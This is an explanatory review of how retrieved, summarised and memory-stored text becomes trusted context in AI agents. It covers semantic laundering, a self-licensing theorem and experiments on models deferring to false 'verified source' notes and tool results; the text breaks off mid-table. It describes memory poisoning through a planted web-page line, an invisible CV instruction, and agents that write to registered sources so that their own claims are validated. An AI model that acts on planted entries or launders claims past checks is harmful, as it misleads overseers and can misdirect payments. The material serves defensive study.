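# Retrieved and summarised text as trusted context in AI systems

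## What does a retrieval system put in front of a language model, and what is known about that text?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a language model with text from outside it to use in its answer. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it. Its training stops at some date and doesn't include a client's files or yesterday's news. So the software around the model searches a document store, a database or the web, adds what it finds to the user's question, and has the model answer from both. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge missing from its training.

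A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces an answer. Part of that text becomes trusted context, which the model, the software or the person reading the answer relies on without further checks. This is usually harmless because most archived text is roughly right. It causes harm when text looks official or approved but nobody has checked it, and several ordinary steps in these systems can make unchecked text look that way.

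### From question to cited answer

Before anyone enters a query, the software splits each document into passages, or chunks. The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens, with some overlap between chunks, and Tang and colleagues note that it splits content mid-thought. This can put "the supplier has changed its bank" in one chunk and "we have not confirmed this yet" in the next, and a later search may return only the first. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Some systems also add generated text at this stage. One method writes questions that a document might answer and appends them to it. Another, RAPTOR, groups chunks, has a model summarise each group, and then summarises the summaries, so the index also includes sentences written by a model.

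Before searching, the software may rewrite the question, expand it or break it into parts. In one technique, HyDE, a model makes up an answer and the software looks for documents that resemble it. A poor rewrite is hard to spot because the system still returns an answer, though a weaker one.

Retrieval systems search for text that resembles the question. Older methods match words, newer ones compare vectors, and many systems combine the two. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes a common form in which the software converts the question into a vector and takes the nearest chunks, without using the language model. A false statement about a supplier's account number is just as near to a question about that number as a true one. A slower, more precise ranking pass often follows, but it still measures relevance. The software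 may also trim the chunks or compress them into a summary before passing them to the model.

The next step is assembly, which by default means pasting the chunks into the prompt. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which compares ways of splitting documents, describes a typical arrangement. The software joined the five best chunks in document order and placed them in a template with one slot for the chunks and one for the question. It had stored each chunk's source document and position as metadata, but the template had no slot for either. GPT-5, which produced the answers, was instructed to state that it could not determine the answer if the context was insufficient. It could therefore assess whether the chunks covered the question, but it had information about who wrote them and whether anyone had checked them only if the chunks happened to include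 it.

Systems that cite their sources have to carry at least an identifier with each passage. One is Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the service before its relaunch for Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming accession talks. In one mode, the software fetched the closest articles from an archive of about 670, which experts had written and editors had approved between 2011 and 2013. In the other, the model searched the web itself. Both modes cited their sources. Five experts flagged at least one cited source in 35% of the web-search answers they reviewed (65 of 187), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged archive articles far less often, and only for being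 out of date, but the archive left many more questions unanswered.

The whole retrieval process can also run in a loop. An agent is a language model that calls tools and takes actions over several steps. In agentic retrieval, the model picks the queries and decides when to stop, and the results of one search shape the next.

### How generated text gets back in

The retrieved text discussed so far was mostly written by other people. A system's own output also returns to the context through memory, handoffs and compaction.

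The most familiar of these is memory, the notes that agents save for use in later tasks. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes persistent memory as a default capability of deployed agents. Memory also works by retrieval. As *MemLineage* (2026) describes it, the host program or the agent writes an entry with a timestamp and any other metadata, and a later search selects a few entries and inserts them into the next prompt. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. A web page contains a line about resuming workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup. The agent reads the page during one task, and its memory-writing step saves the line as a "user workflow memory". In a later task the note looks like a habit of the user's, although it came only from a stranger's web page.

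Handoffs occur when several agents share a job. Weber describes a common design in which a manager agent divides a task, writes a prompt for each worker agent, and may pass the results to another agent to combine, so each agent's output becomes the next one's input. Automated workflows sometimes include checkpoints, which are the only points where a person inspects the intermediate results. A handoff can also end at a checker, a model or program that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. The checker usually receives a rewritten account of events without the evidence. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how often the word "unverified" is dropped in this arrangement.

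Agents use compaction when a long task would outgrow the model's context window, which is the number of tokens it can accept at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this. As the limit approaches, Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed request for a summary, and the summary replaces the history in every later step. The next compaction then summarises text that already includes the previous summary. The full transcript often survives in storage, but the agent no longer works from it because going back each time would be slow and expensive. For a single query, the paper puts the cost of re-deriving a 100,000-token summary from 800,000 tokens of history with Claude Fable 5 at $13, and the time at about 26 minutes.

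Agents differ in what they preserve when they compact their context. According to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), Codex-style compaction keeps the user's past instructions alongside the summary. An email or database reply that came in through a tool survives only as far as the summary includes it. The paper's own method selects original messages instead of writing a summary. Selected messages keep their qualifications, but the method can still drop a whole message that corrected an earlier one.

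### Message roles and the single stream

Chat models receive some information about where text came from. The application sends a list of messages, each with a role. System messages hold the operator's rules, user messages the request, assistant messages the model's earlier output, and tool messages the results of searches and other programs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines the role as the source of a message and adds a separate role for developers. Under the spec, the role also determines which instructions take priority when they conflict, and instructions in tool and assistant messages have no authority by default. OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking.

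However, a message's role is weak evidence of where its text came from, because the application sets the role. The *Model Spec* allows developers to send "assistant" messages that the model never generated, and it describes the user role as, among other things, a catch-all for data. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists tool results under both the user and tool roles. A retrieved web page can therefore reach the model under the same role as the customer's own words.

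The hierarchy also covers only instructions, not factual claims. Suppose a retrieved email contains two sentences, "pay this invoice today" and "our account number has changed". A model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will not obey the first, but the hierarchy has no rule for whether to believe the second.

A language model receives the messages from all roles as a single sequence of tokens. In OpenAI's *harmony response format*, made for its open gpt-oss models, each message consists of an opening marker, the role, a marker that opens the content, the content and a closing marker. Other model families use different markers for the same roles, which *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents model by model. Training teaches a model to respond differently to text between different markers, but no barrier inside the model enforces the difference. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection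 (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a model only predicts the next token and makes no internal distinction between data and instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that in gpt-oss-20b, the style of a text outweighed its role markers in how the model represented its source.

### Content, provenance, verification status and workflow status

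Four facts about a piece of text are easy to run together:

- its content, meaning the claim it makes;
- its provenance, the record of where it came from and what people or programs did to it on the way;
- its verification status, meaning whether anyone has checked the claim, who did so and how;
- its workflow status, the stage an item has reached in an organisation's process, such as pending, approved or rejected.

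A support ticket in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in business software, contains all four. A customer asked over chat for a copy of an insurance ID card. The agent wrote a paragraph recording that the name and date of birth matched the customer file, but that full verification was impossible because the customer could not supply a policy number or a security answer. It set a separate workflow status field to "pending". A program that reads only that field finds an open ticket and no information about the customer's identity. The paragraph begins "Identity check completed to partial verification only", so a summary that kept only the first three words would reverse the meaning without inventing anything.

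Knowing one of the four rarely establishes another. A manager can approve a request that nobody verified, and a bank can confirm an account that the manager later rejects. Editors approved every article in the Icelandic archive, but some were out of date by 2026. Xu and colleagues point out that authenticating a tool establishes the provenance of its reply, but that a reply built on outside data deserves no more trust than that data. Repeating a claim does not verify it either. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* counts an internal registry and a bank's confirmation as two independent supports for a claim, but not two copies of one web page.

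### The supplier's new bank details

In an invented example, a company receives an email in a supplier's name with new bank details. A clerk copies them into a ticket and sets its status to "pending verification", because someone still has to ring the supplier on a number already on file. Before anyone does, a model summarises recent tickets and includes the sentence "details updated and approved". The software saves the summary in the company's document store.

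| Text | Where it came from | Has anyone checked the details? | Workflow status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email | A sender using the supplier's name | No | None yet |
| The ticket | A clerk, copying the email | No, the call is still to come | Pending verification |
| The summary | A model, working from the ticket | No | Its wording implies approval; the ticket is still pending |

A week later an invoice falls due. A payment agent with a tool for making transfers searches for the supplier's current bank details and retrieves the summary, which is a good search result because it is short, recent and on the subject. The agent would have a contradiction in its context if the search had also returned the ticket, but it returned only the summary. Any source label on the summary would probably identify it, correctly, as an internal document. Even the word "updated" is partly right, since the clerk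 did enter a new number. But the ticket database is the system of record, meaning that its entry counts as the official state of the request, and that entry is still "pending verification". The search did not check that field. Whether the email was honest or fraudulent affects only where the money goes.

Hallucination is a model's production of statements that its input does not support. The summariser may have hallucinated the word "approved", but the payment agent accurately repeats a context that is wrong. Indirect prompt injection requires someone to plant a hidden command in text that the system will process. David C gives the example of a CV containing an invisible instruction for the software to approve the candidate. The summary contains no such command, and Hu argues that in cases like this an ordinary handoff that loses a claim's status is enough to cause the error.

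## How can a claim gain standing without gaining evidence?

In the supplier example, the company's only evidence for the new account number was the email. The model's summary added no evidence, but the payment agent then treated the number as settled. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, use the term "semantic laundering" for this kind of change, in which a weakly supported claim passes through an interface that the system trusts and gains the standing of an observation. Their paper is conceptual, with definitions, short code sketches and a theorem but no measurements.

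### Warrant

Romanchuk and Bondar take the term warrant from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, where it means whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that people can hold a true belief for good reasons and still be right only by luck. If the supplier's email is honest, the payment reaches the right account, but the agent's reason for sending it was a word that a summariser made up. Romanchuk and Bondar see semantic laundering as a Gettier problem that software design produces regularly.

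They define the warrant of a claim P as a pair:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

O is the set of observations that ground P, and I is the set of admissible inference rules that lead from O to P. A rule is admissible only if someone has independently established that it is correct, as with a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. A language model's output does not qualify. One warrant is stronger than another if it contains everything in the other plus something more, so a step raises warrant only by adding a new observation or a newly validated rule. Ringing the supplier adds an observation, but a more fluent summary of the ticket adds neither an observation nor a validated rule, even if a much better model writes it.

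This ordering cannot rank a phone call to the supplier against a letter from the bank, because neither set of observations contains the other. It also leaves out evidence against a claim. If the supplier answered the phone and denied the change, O would still contain the email but not the denial.

A further principle, warrant erosion, is that summarising and other interpretive steps do not automatically preserve the link between a claim and whatever makes it true, though a careful summary may. Bondar (2026), in *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, a draft specification that expired in September, states a stronger version, that interpretation can lose observations and rules but never gain them. That holds for a summariser that sees only the ticket, but not for a clerk who compares the ticket with an old invoice.

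### The four conditions for laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar define laundering at a boundary B, which can be a tool call, another interface or a model. It occurs when four conditions hold:

1. There is a claim P₁ with weak warrant.
2. P₁ passes through B.
3. A claim P₂ comes out with strong warrant.
4. No step between P₁ and P₂ adds an observation or a validated rule.

In symbols, where ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and":

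SL(B) = ∃P₁, P₂ : warrant(P₁) = weak ∧ P₂ = B(P₁) ∧ warrant(P₂) = strong ∧ epistemic inferences(P₂) = epistemic inferences(P₁)

No pair of claims could meet this definition if it is taken literally. If warrant consists of observations and rules, and nothing has added either, P₂ cannot have a stronger warrant than P₁. The definition works only if "strong" describes the standing the system assigns to P₂, regardless of its actual support. Bondar makes this explicit in the later draft, where laundering occurs when a claim arrives through a trusted tool without a signed attestation from an institution, and the agent assigns it enough warrant to use.

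Status laundering is a broader term for any case in which a claim looks verified because a system passed it on, even though no evidence was added. It includes the mechanism Hu studies, in which a handoff drops the word "unverified". Hu credits Romanchuk and Bondar with naming the risk and notes that earlier work had not measured how losing the status changes a checker's decisions. Both mechanisms occur in the supplier example, first in the summary and then in the document store.

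The vocabulary is not settled. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) uses "semantic laundering" for a rewrite that removes security labels from a text but keeps its meaning. In its example, a sentence about a bug in "Project Titan" becomes "Improved login security" after two rewrites. A filter that searches for the project's name then no longer flags the text as confidential.

### Three classes of tool

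Romanchuk and Bondar trace the problem to agent software that records all tool results the same way. They divide tools into three classes, shown here with examples from the supplier case.

| Class | What the tool does | Example | Can its result serve as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reads the state of something outside the agent | Looking up the ticket's status field | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms existing observations by a fixed procedure | Adding up the unpaid invoices | Yes |
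| Generator | Produces new claims with a model | Asking a model whether the change of account looks risky | No |

The main example is a tool called risk_assessor. Its function sends a language model the words "Assess risk" and the name of a task, and returns the model's answer. For "Task X" the answer is "High risk", and the next line of code adds that answer to the agent's context as an observation.

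In a longer version of the example, an agent running on GPT-5 mini receives a list of tools with only a name and a description for each. It calls a tool described as "Assesses task risk", which passes the question to GPT-5.2. The program puts the reply in a message with the tool role and asks the agent to suggest an action. Neither the list nor the message indicates that the reply is a model's opinion, so it has the same label as a database reading. Whether models believe a claim more because of this label has to be tested by experiment.

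In another example, an analyst agent claims that Task X should have priority. A validator agent, also a model, replies that the analysis is correct. The program adds this reply to the claim's list of evidence and sets the claim's status to "validated". This status is worse than a misleading message because other software may act on it without reading the text.

The paper argues that such systems cannot satisfy regulators who require traceable decisions, because an investigator who asks why the system acted learns only that an expert model recommended it. This claim is too strong if the software also keeps the expert model's inputs. The investigator could then see which documents the model had, though not whether its answer followed from them.

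### Trust in the channel and trust in how the text was produced

The paper contrasts two short functions for grading a claim. The first grades by channel, returning "strong" if the claim came from a tool and "weak" otherwise. Its replacement grades by the tool's class, returning "strong" for an observer's result with the status "confirmed" and "weak" for a generator's output, whichever channel delivered it. The paper calls this content-based warrant, but the function checks only what kind of process produced the claim, not the claim's content.

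The replacement sketch has faults. A computation tool's result falls through to the last line, which returns "weak". The correct total of confirmed invoices would get the same grade as a model's guess, even though such results count as observations elsewhere in the paper. The function also depends on the word "confirmed" without specifying who may set it. If a model can, as in the validator sketch, it can still give a claim standing without evidence by setting a different field.

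### The self-licensing theorem

The paper's central result is the "theorem of inevitable self-licensing". Self-licensing means that a system's own generated claims help to decide how much standing its generated claims receive. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The agent's outputs and the tools' outputs belong to one type, the set of propositions P, and the software treats them as interchangeable.
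- The software accepts tool results as observations, whatever kind of tool produced them. In symbols, O ⊂ P.
- A function A gives each proposition a status, which is assertive (the system may state it outright), conditional or refusal. Propositions generated by a language model may influence this function.

Under these assumptions, the authors claim, circular justification is inevitable. Their proof sketch uses an agent, LLM₁, and an "expert" model, LLM₂, inside a tool T:

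1. LLM₁ generates a proposition p₁.
2. The tool passes p₁ to LLM₂ and returns p₂ = T(LLM₂(p₁)).
3. The software accepts p₂ as an observation, because it accepts every tool result as one.
4. The status function uses p₂ as an input when it sets A(p₁), the status of p₁.
5. Since p₂ is also in P, a proposition of the same type determines the status of p₁.
6. So a product of the same epistemic process that generated p₁ influences the status of p₁.

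Under the assumption about status, generated text "may" influence which claims the system asserts. If "may" means that it does, the assumption is already close to the conclusion and the tools hardly matter. If "may" means only that it can, the proof shows that circular justification is possible, not that it is inevitable. The assumptions also do not require any tool to contain a model, yet Romanchuk and Bondar concede that accepting all tool results becomes a problem only when generators are among the tools.

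The move from "same type" to "circular" is also doubtful. Suppose an agent writes "the cold store is too warm" and then reads 9°C from a thermometer. The reading is also in P, since O is part of P, and it settles the status of the agent's claim, but nobody would call that circular. A justification is circular when p₂ supports p₁ only if p₁ is already true. In the proof, p₁ is only the question put to LLM₂, which could answer no. The last step therefore depends on the phrase "same epistemic process", but no assumption establishes that the process is the same. LLM₂ could be a different model with different documents.

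If software files every tool result as an observation and some tools contain models, its records do not show whether a claim's status rests on an observation or on a model's opinion. The paper points out that a better model may give better opinions but will not fix the records. It says these assumptions match the dominant pattern in agent software and cites frameworks such as LangChain, but it does not survey deployed systems.

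### Can a second model add evidence?

Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that using one model to judge another is structurally unsound unless the system separates observations from generated claims. But by their own definition of warrant, a second model can contribute a great deal if it makes its own observations. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges confined to the text they receive from judges that can run code or read files and database records. Only the second kind can produce outside observations, such as whether a code patch works when run. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) describes a judge that assesses reasoning about programming tasks. When the reasoning depends on how a library function behaves, the judge searches for outside evidence and compares the claim with it before giving a score. In the supplier case, an agent that checked the account holder's name with the bank would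 add evidence.

The three tool classes handle such a judge badly. Because it is a model, it counts as a generator, and the replacement function grades everything it returns as weak. But its report may contain both a test's output and an opinion about that output. To grade the two differently, the software would have to take the test log directly from the program that ran the test and store the opinion separately.

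A second model that only reads the same text is a harder case. On the strict definition it adds nothing. In practice its opinion has some value, though much less than a full independent vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They estimated how many independent judges a panel was worth with this formula:

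n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ̄ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄) independent judges. For ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, ρ̄ was 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4. These figures describe statistical precision and do not predict how often a majority vote is right.

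Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators set the correct answer. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine models agreed. Agreement was therefore informative, though some of the higher accuracy probably arose because the unanimous items were easier. Nine independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of unanimous items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, and so overrates models that are less accurate than itself.

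These results count against the view that a second opinion is worth nothing. Romanchuk and Bondar rule out any such value by stipulating that no quality of the generating model can ground a claim. But thermometers also make errors, and people rely on them because someone has measured how large the errors are. A model with a known error rate on a narrow task is in a similar position. The judges in these experiments could work from the text in front of them. The supplier case is different because the summary doesn't show whether anyone has called the supplier, so nine models reading it would have no more evidence than one.

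Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, go further by grading warrant according to how stable a recommendation is. Their tests repeat the prompt, reword it or reorder its options, add specific details, and then move the decision to broader or related contexts. A recommendation that changes on repetition or rewording has no warrant, and one that stays the same in every test has strong warrant. On 100 choices between two options, higher grades were associated with more agreement among independent people for all seven models, significantly for six. Agreement does not establish correctness, however, and Vardi and Sedoc designed the method for decisions where no ground truth is available. The payment agent could recommend the new account under every rewording, since each prompt would contain the same false "approved". Adding the detail "nobody has rung the supplier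 yet" might well change its recommendation, but someone would have to think to test it.

### Does a database entry written by a model count as an observation?

Romanchuk and Bondar class database queries as observers because a query returns "actual external world state". A query does return the actual record, but the record may be wrong about what it describes. The supplier summary is in a document store, so the search that finds it is an observer in their scheme. If anything had marked the document "confirmed", their replacement function would grade "details updated and approved" as strong, so their remedy can pass text that it should stop.

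A query shows that an entry exists and what it contains, which can be enough to establish workflow status. The ticket database is the system of record, so if its status field is "approved", the request is officially approved, even if a model set the field by mistake. But the entry doesn't show that anyone checked the supplier's bank account.

In the March draft, Bondar calls this problem "mediated self-licensing". An agent writes its own text to a registered source and later queries that source. The text comes back with a valid signature and carries the source's institutional standing. Bondar wrote a small formal model of the scheme in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used its checking software to search the model's possible states. When the agent could not write to the sources or influence them, the checker explored 286 states and found no self-licensing. Without that restriction,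 it found a case in three transitions. The check shows that self-licensing is possible in the model, but it doesn't measure how often real agents do it.

One safeguard in the draft gives zero warrant to text that the querying agent wrote. It would miss the supplier summary, because one agent wrote the summary and another retrieved it. Denying every agent write access to registered sources would block the summary. The draft's rule for chains of sources would also help, because it gives the final claim the standing of the weakest source, so the summary could rank no higher than the email. But the software can apply that rule only if the summary still includes a record of the email. People can also enter unchecked claims, as the clerk did by putting the same number in the ticket.

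## Do language models believe a claim more when it is labelled as a source or returned by a tool?

Language models usually do, if "believe" means giving the claim as their answer, which is how these experiments measure it. In most models that researchers tested in 2026, a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a verified source changed many correct answers, and usually more than a user's endorsement did. The evidence about tool results is mixed. Claude Opus 5 followed a false record from a tool far more often than it followed an earlier assistant message, but it followed plain text at least as often when the user had said beforehand that the text was part of the task.

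### The same wrong answer from a source and from a user

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, one right and one wrong option, and a request for a one-sentence answer. In the main condition, a note before the question began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and gave the wrong option. There was no actual source. Kumar and Chopra counted how often each model switched to the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the note. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, correctly answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, but changed its answer to Saturn when the note named Saturn.

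| Model | Wrong answers without the note | Correct answers that flipped with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Knowing the answers did little to stop the models from changing them. Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well without the note, but Grok changed its answers twice as often when the note was added. The figure for OLMo-3.1 is harder to interpret because, with two options and a 53% error rate, many of its correct answers may have been guesses.

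The wording of the note also mattered. In the five models with downloadable weights, a hedged note ("One source suggests the answer might be...") caused the fewest flips and the "verified source" note caused the most. Gemma-4, for example, answered wrongly about 13% of the time after the hedged note and 21% after a more assertive one, but this jumped to 66–67% after notes that mentioned a verified source. All the notes named the same wrong answer, so naming it does not by itself explain the difference.

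For comparison, Kumar and Chopra had the user claim to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of the wrong answer. On 1,024 questions, the source note raised Grok's wrong-answer rate by 79.6 percentage points and the user's claim raised it by 0.8. For GPT-OSS, the increases were 79.3 and 20.8 points. GPT-5.4's rate rose by 34.5 points after the source note and fell slightly after the user's claim. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

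The speaker isn't the only difference in that comparison, since "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified" and the user's claim came after the question. In a stricter test on three models, each prompt first named the speaker, as either a verified expert source or the user, and then quoted the same claim. The gap between source and user shrank by about two-fifths but was still 20 to 50 points, depending on the model.

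### Why Gemini-3.1-Pro may not be immune

Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly reacted to either the source or the user. Kumar and Chopra treat this as a real exception, because the same prompts affected the other seven models. But Zhou, Sang and colleagues found in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) that Gemini-3.1-Pro does follow notes placed in the system message.

In one study, eight frontier models answered 105 trivia questions, each once with a note naming the right answer and once with a note naming a wrong one. A note counted as influential if the model gave the answer it named, but gave that answer at most once in four attempts without the note. Neutrally worded notes influenced Gemini 3.1 Pro in 106 of at most 210 cases. Gemini seldom gets trivia wrong unaided, so most of those 106 notes probably named wrong answers.

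Zhou and colleagues also tried a note that presented the answer as the session's answer key, "for grading only". This note sounds more official than the neutral one, but it changed fewer answers in all eight models. For GPT-5, it changed 8 answers, while the neutral note changed 86. The phrase "for grading only" may have implied that the model was not supposed to use the answer. If so, a label's effect depends on what it implies the model should do with the text, as well as on how authoritative it sounds.

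### Are deference to sources and deference to users the same thing inside a model?

Developers already train models to be less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with users. If deference to sources comes from the same internal process as sycophancy, that training should reduce it too. Kumar and Chopra tested this with a technique called direction removal.

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations for prompts with a wrong source note and subtracted the average for prompts without one. The result is a "source direction", the typical change that the note causes. They calculated a "user direction" in the same way. They then ran the model again and subtracted from its activations whatever part lay along one of these directions:

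h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

Here h is the activation, v̂ is the direction scaled to length one, and h · v̂ measures how far h extends along v̂. Removing this component takes away part of the model's response to the note without changing the prompt. If one process handled both kinds of deference, removing either direction should affect both similarly.

| Model | Direction removed | Change in wrong answers after a source note | Change after a user's claim |
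|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing each direction mainly reduced the matching kind of deference. The result was less clear-cut in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced deference to users about as much as removing the user direction did. As a control, Kumar and Chopra removed a direction associated with the model's general assistant persona, and this had almost no effect in these three models. In OLMo-2, removing the persona direction had as much effect as removing the source direction, so they drew no causal conclusion from that model. In Gemma-4, the directions they found did not control the answers at all.

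The source and user directions are also nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents "somebody endorsed this answer" and a small remainder represents who did, but they have not isolated the two parts. A second experiment supports the role of the speaker. They left the text unchanged and shifted the activations at the note from the typical source pattern towards the user pattern, which closed 55–61% of the gap between the two kinds of deference in the same three models.

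A standard method for reducing sycophancy did much less, lowering agreement with wrong sources by 3 to 17 points. A model made less sycophantic towards users may therefore still accept a false source note. Removing a more general authority direction cut Qwen3.5's rate of wrong trivia answers from 42.7% to 5.2%, but cut GPT-OSS's only from 59.9% to 44.0%. Kumar and Chopra did not check whether the altered models still benefit from correct sources, which is the main reason to give a model sources.

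### Does a more senior expert have more influence?

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the stated expertise of the person endorsing an answer. They took multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets, one legal dataset and one algebra dataset, and added a line such as "A Professor thinks the answer is B". Each field had four levels of expertise. The medical levels were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. Every question appeared nine times: once without an endorsement, once per level with the right answer endorsed, and once per level with a wrong answer endorsed. The eleven models all had downloadable weights and at most 32 billion parameters.

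The clearest example is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the medical dataset MedQA, where it answered 54.3% of questions correctly without help.

| Endorser | Change in accuracy, right answer endorsed | Change in accuracy, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
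| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

When the physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model's probabilities also became more concentrated, so it was more confident but less accurate. Accuracy fell when a student endorsed the correct answer, as if the model gave that answer less weight because a beginner had chosen it.

Mammen and colleagues describe this gradient as consistent across models and datasets, but their table contains exceptions. On the algebra problems, Phi-4's accuracy rose by about 23 points when either a high-school student or a professor endorsed the correct answer, and by less when the endorser was at one of the two levels between them. Accuracy even rose after some endorsements of wrong answers, including by 18 points for Qwen-2.5-14B on MedQA when the endorser was a first-year student.

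The scoring method may account for some of this. Mammen and colleagues read the probability that each model assigned to the answer letters instead of letting it write out an answer. Several baselines were close to chance, so almost any hint could help. The method also weakens their conclusion that reasoning models are just as susceptible as others, because reasoning models normally work through a problem in writing before they answer.

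Giving more weight to a physician than to a first-year student is sensible, because a model that ignored the difference would do worse if physicians are right more often. The experiment cannot show how much deference would be too much, because the researchers decided when the physician was right. It does show that a job title is enough to produce the effect, since the endorsement gave no reasons and no evidence that the physician existed. Anyone who can write to the model's context can add such a line.

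### A wrong number from a calculator

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, presented wrong values to nine models with downloadable weights, either as a tool's output or as a sentence from the user. In one example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. All nine models adopted the wrong value more often when it came from the tool.

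The user's wording mattered more than which tool the message named, which made little difference. All nine models gave more wrong answers when the user wrote "My calculator showed" followed by the wrong value than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of 17.6 percentage points. Nobody had run a calculator in either case, so the models were responding to a claim about where the number came from, which a user could make as easily as a tool.

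Kawada and Kellis describe the change in a model's answer with an equation, here in simplified notation:

log [p(v) / p(y)] = w · log [q(v) / q(y)] + t

The candidate v is the value in the message, and y is some other answer. The model's probabilities are q before it sees the message and p afterwards. The message shifts the model towards v by t, and w measures how much the model's initial preference still counts. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how to update on evidence, w would be 1, because new evidence adds to that preference without erasing any of it.

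The weight on the model's initial preference was between 0.30 and 0.85 when the value came from a user, and between 0.00 and 0.44 when it came from a tool. Tool results therefore pushed the model more strongly towards the supplied value and also reduced the influence of its initial preference more than user-supplied values did. In the smaller of the two Gemma models, the weight was zero for tool results, so the model's initial preference between the two answers had no effect.

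However, a model does not accept all tool results equally readily. The larger Gemma model accepted its own most common mistake 65% of the time when the message repeated it, but comparable wrong values only 6% of the time. A tool that makes the same mistakes as the model is therefore more dangerous than one that makes random mistakes at the same rate.

A language model can recognise that a solution is wrong and still repeat it when the solution is supplied with the problem. Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models on logic problems in which a proposed solution either satisfies all the conditions or does not. They asked the models to judge wrong solutions and, separately, to solve the same problems with those solutions supplied. When a model had correctly rejected a solution as a judge, it still gave that solution as its own answer 93–100% of the time.

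### Claude Opus 5 and the false record

In the trivia and arithmetic experiments, the model could often have answered without help, but an agent has to look up a supplier's bank details. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) created a small task for Claude Opus 5 in which the model also could not answer without help. The task was motivated by the case of an agent that saves a guess and later retrieves it.

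Each conversation asked for the colour code of an item with a meaningless name. The model had to reply AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN, where ABSTAIN meant that the context did not give enough basis for choosing a code. In the trials that tested for false claims, Bronder planted a wrong code somewhere in the conversation and left out the right one.

In both of the first two studies, the user named the item and asked the model to retrieve a particular record. A tool call, a tool result and an assistant message followed, and then the question. Bronder had written this history in advance, and no tool ran. The planted code appeared in either the tool result or the assistant message, and the other message concerned a different item.

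| Study | Where the false code appeared | Times Opus 5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (9 August) | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
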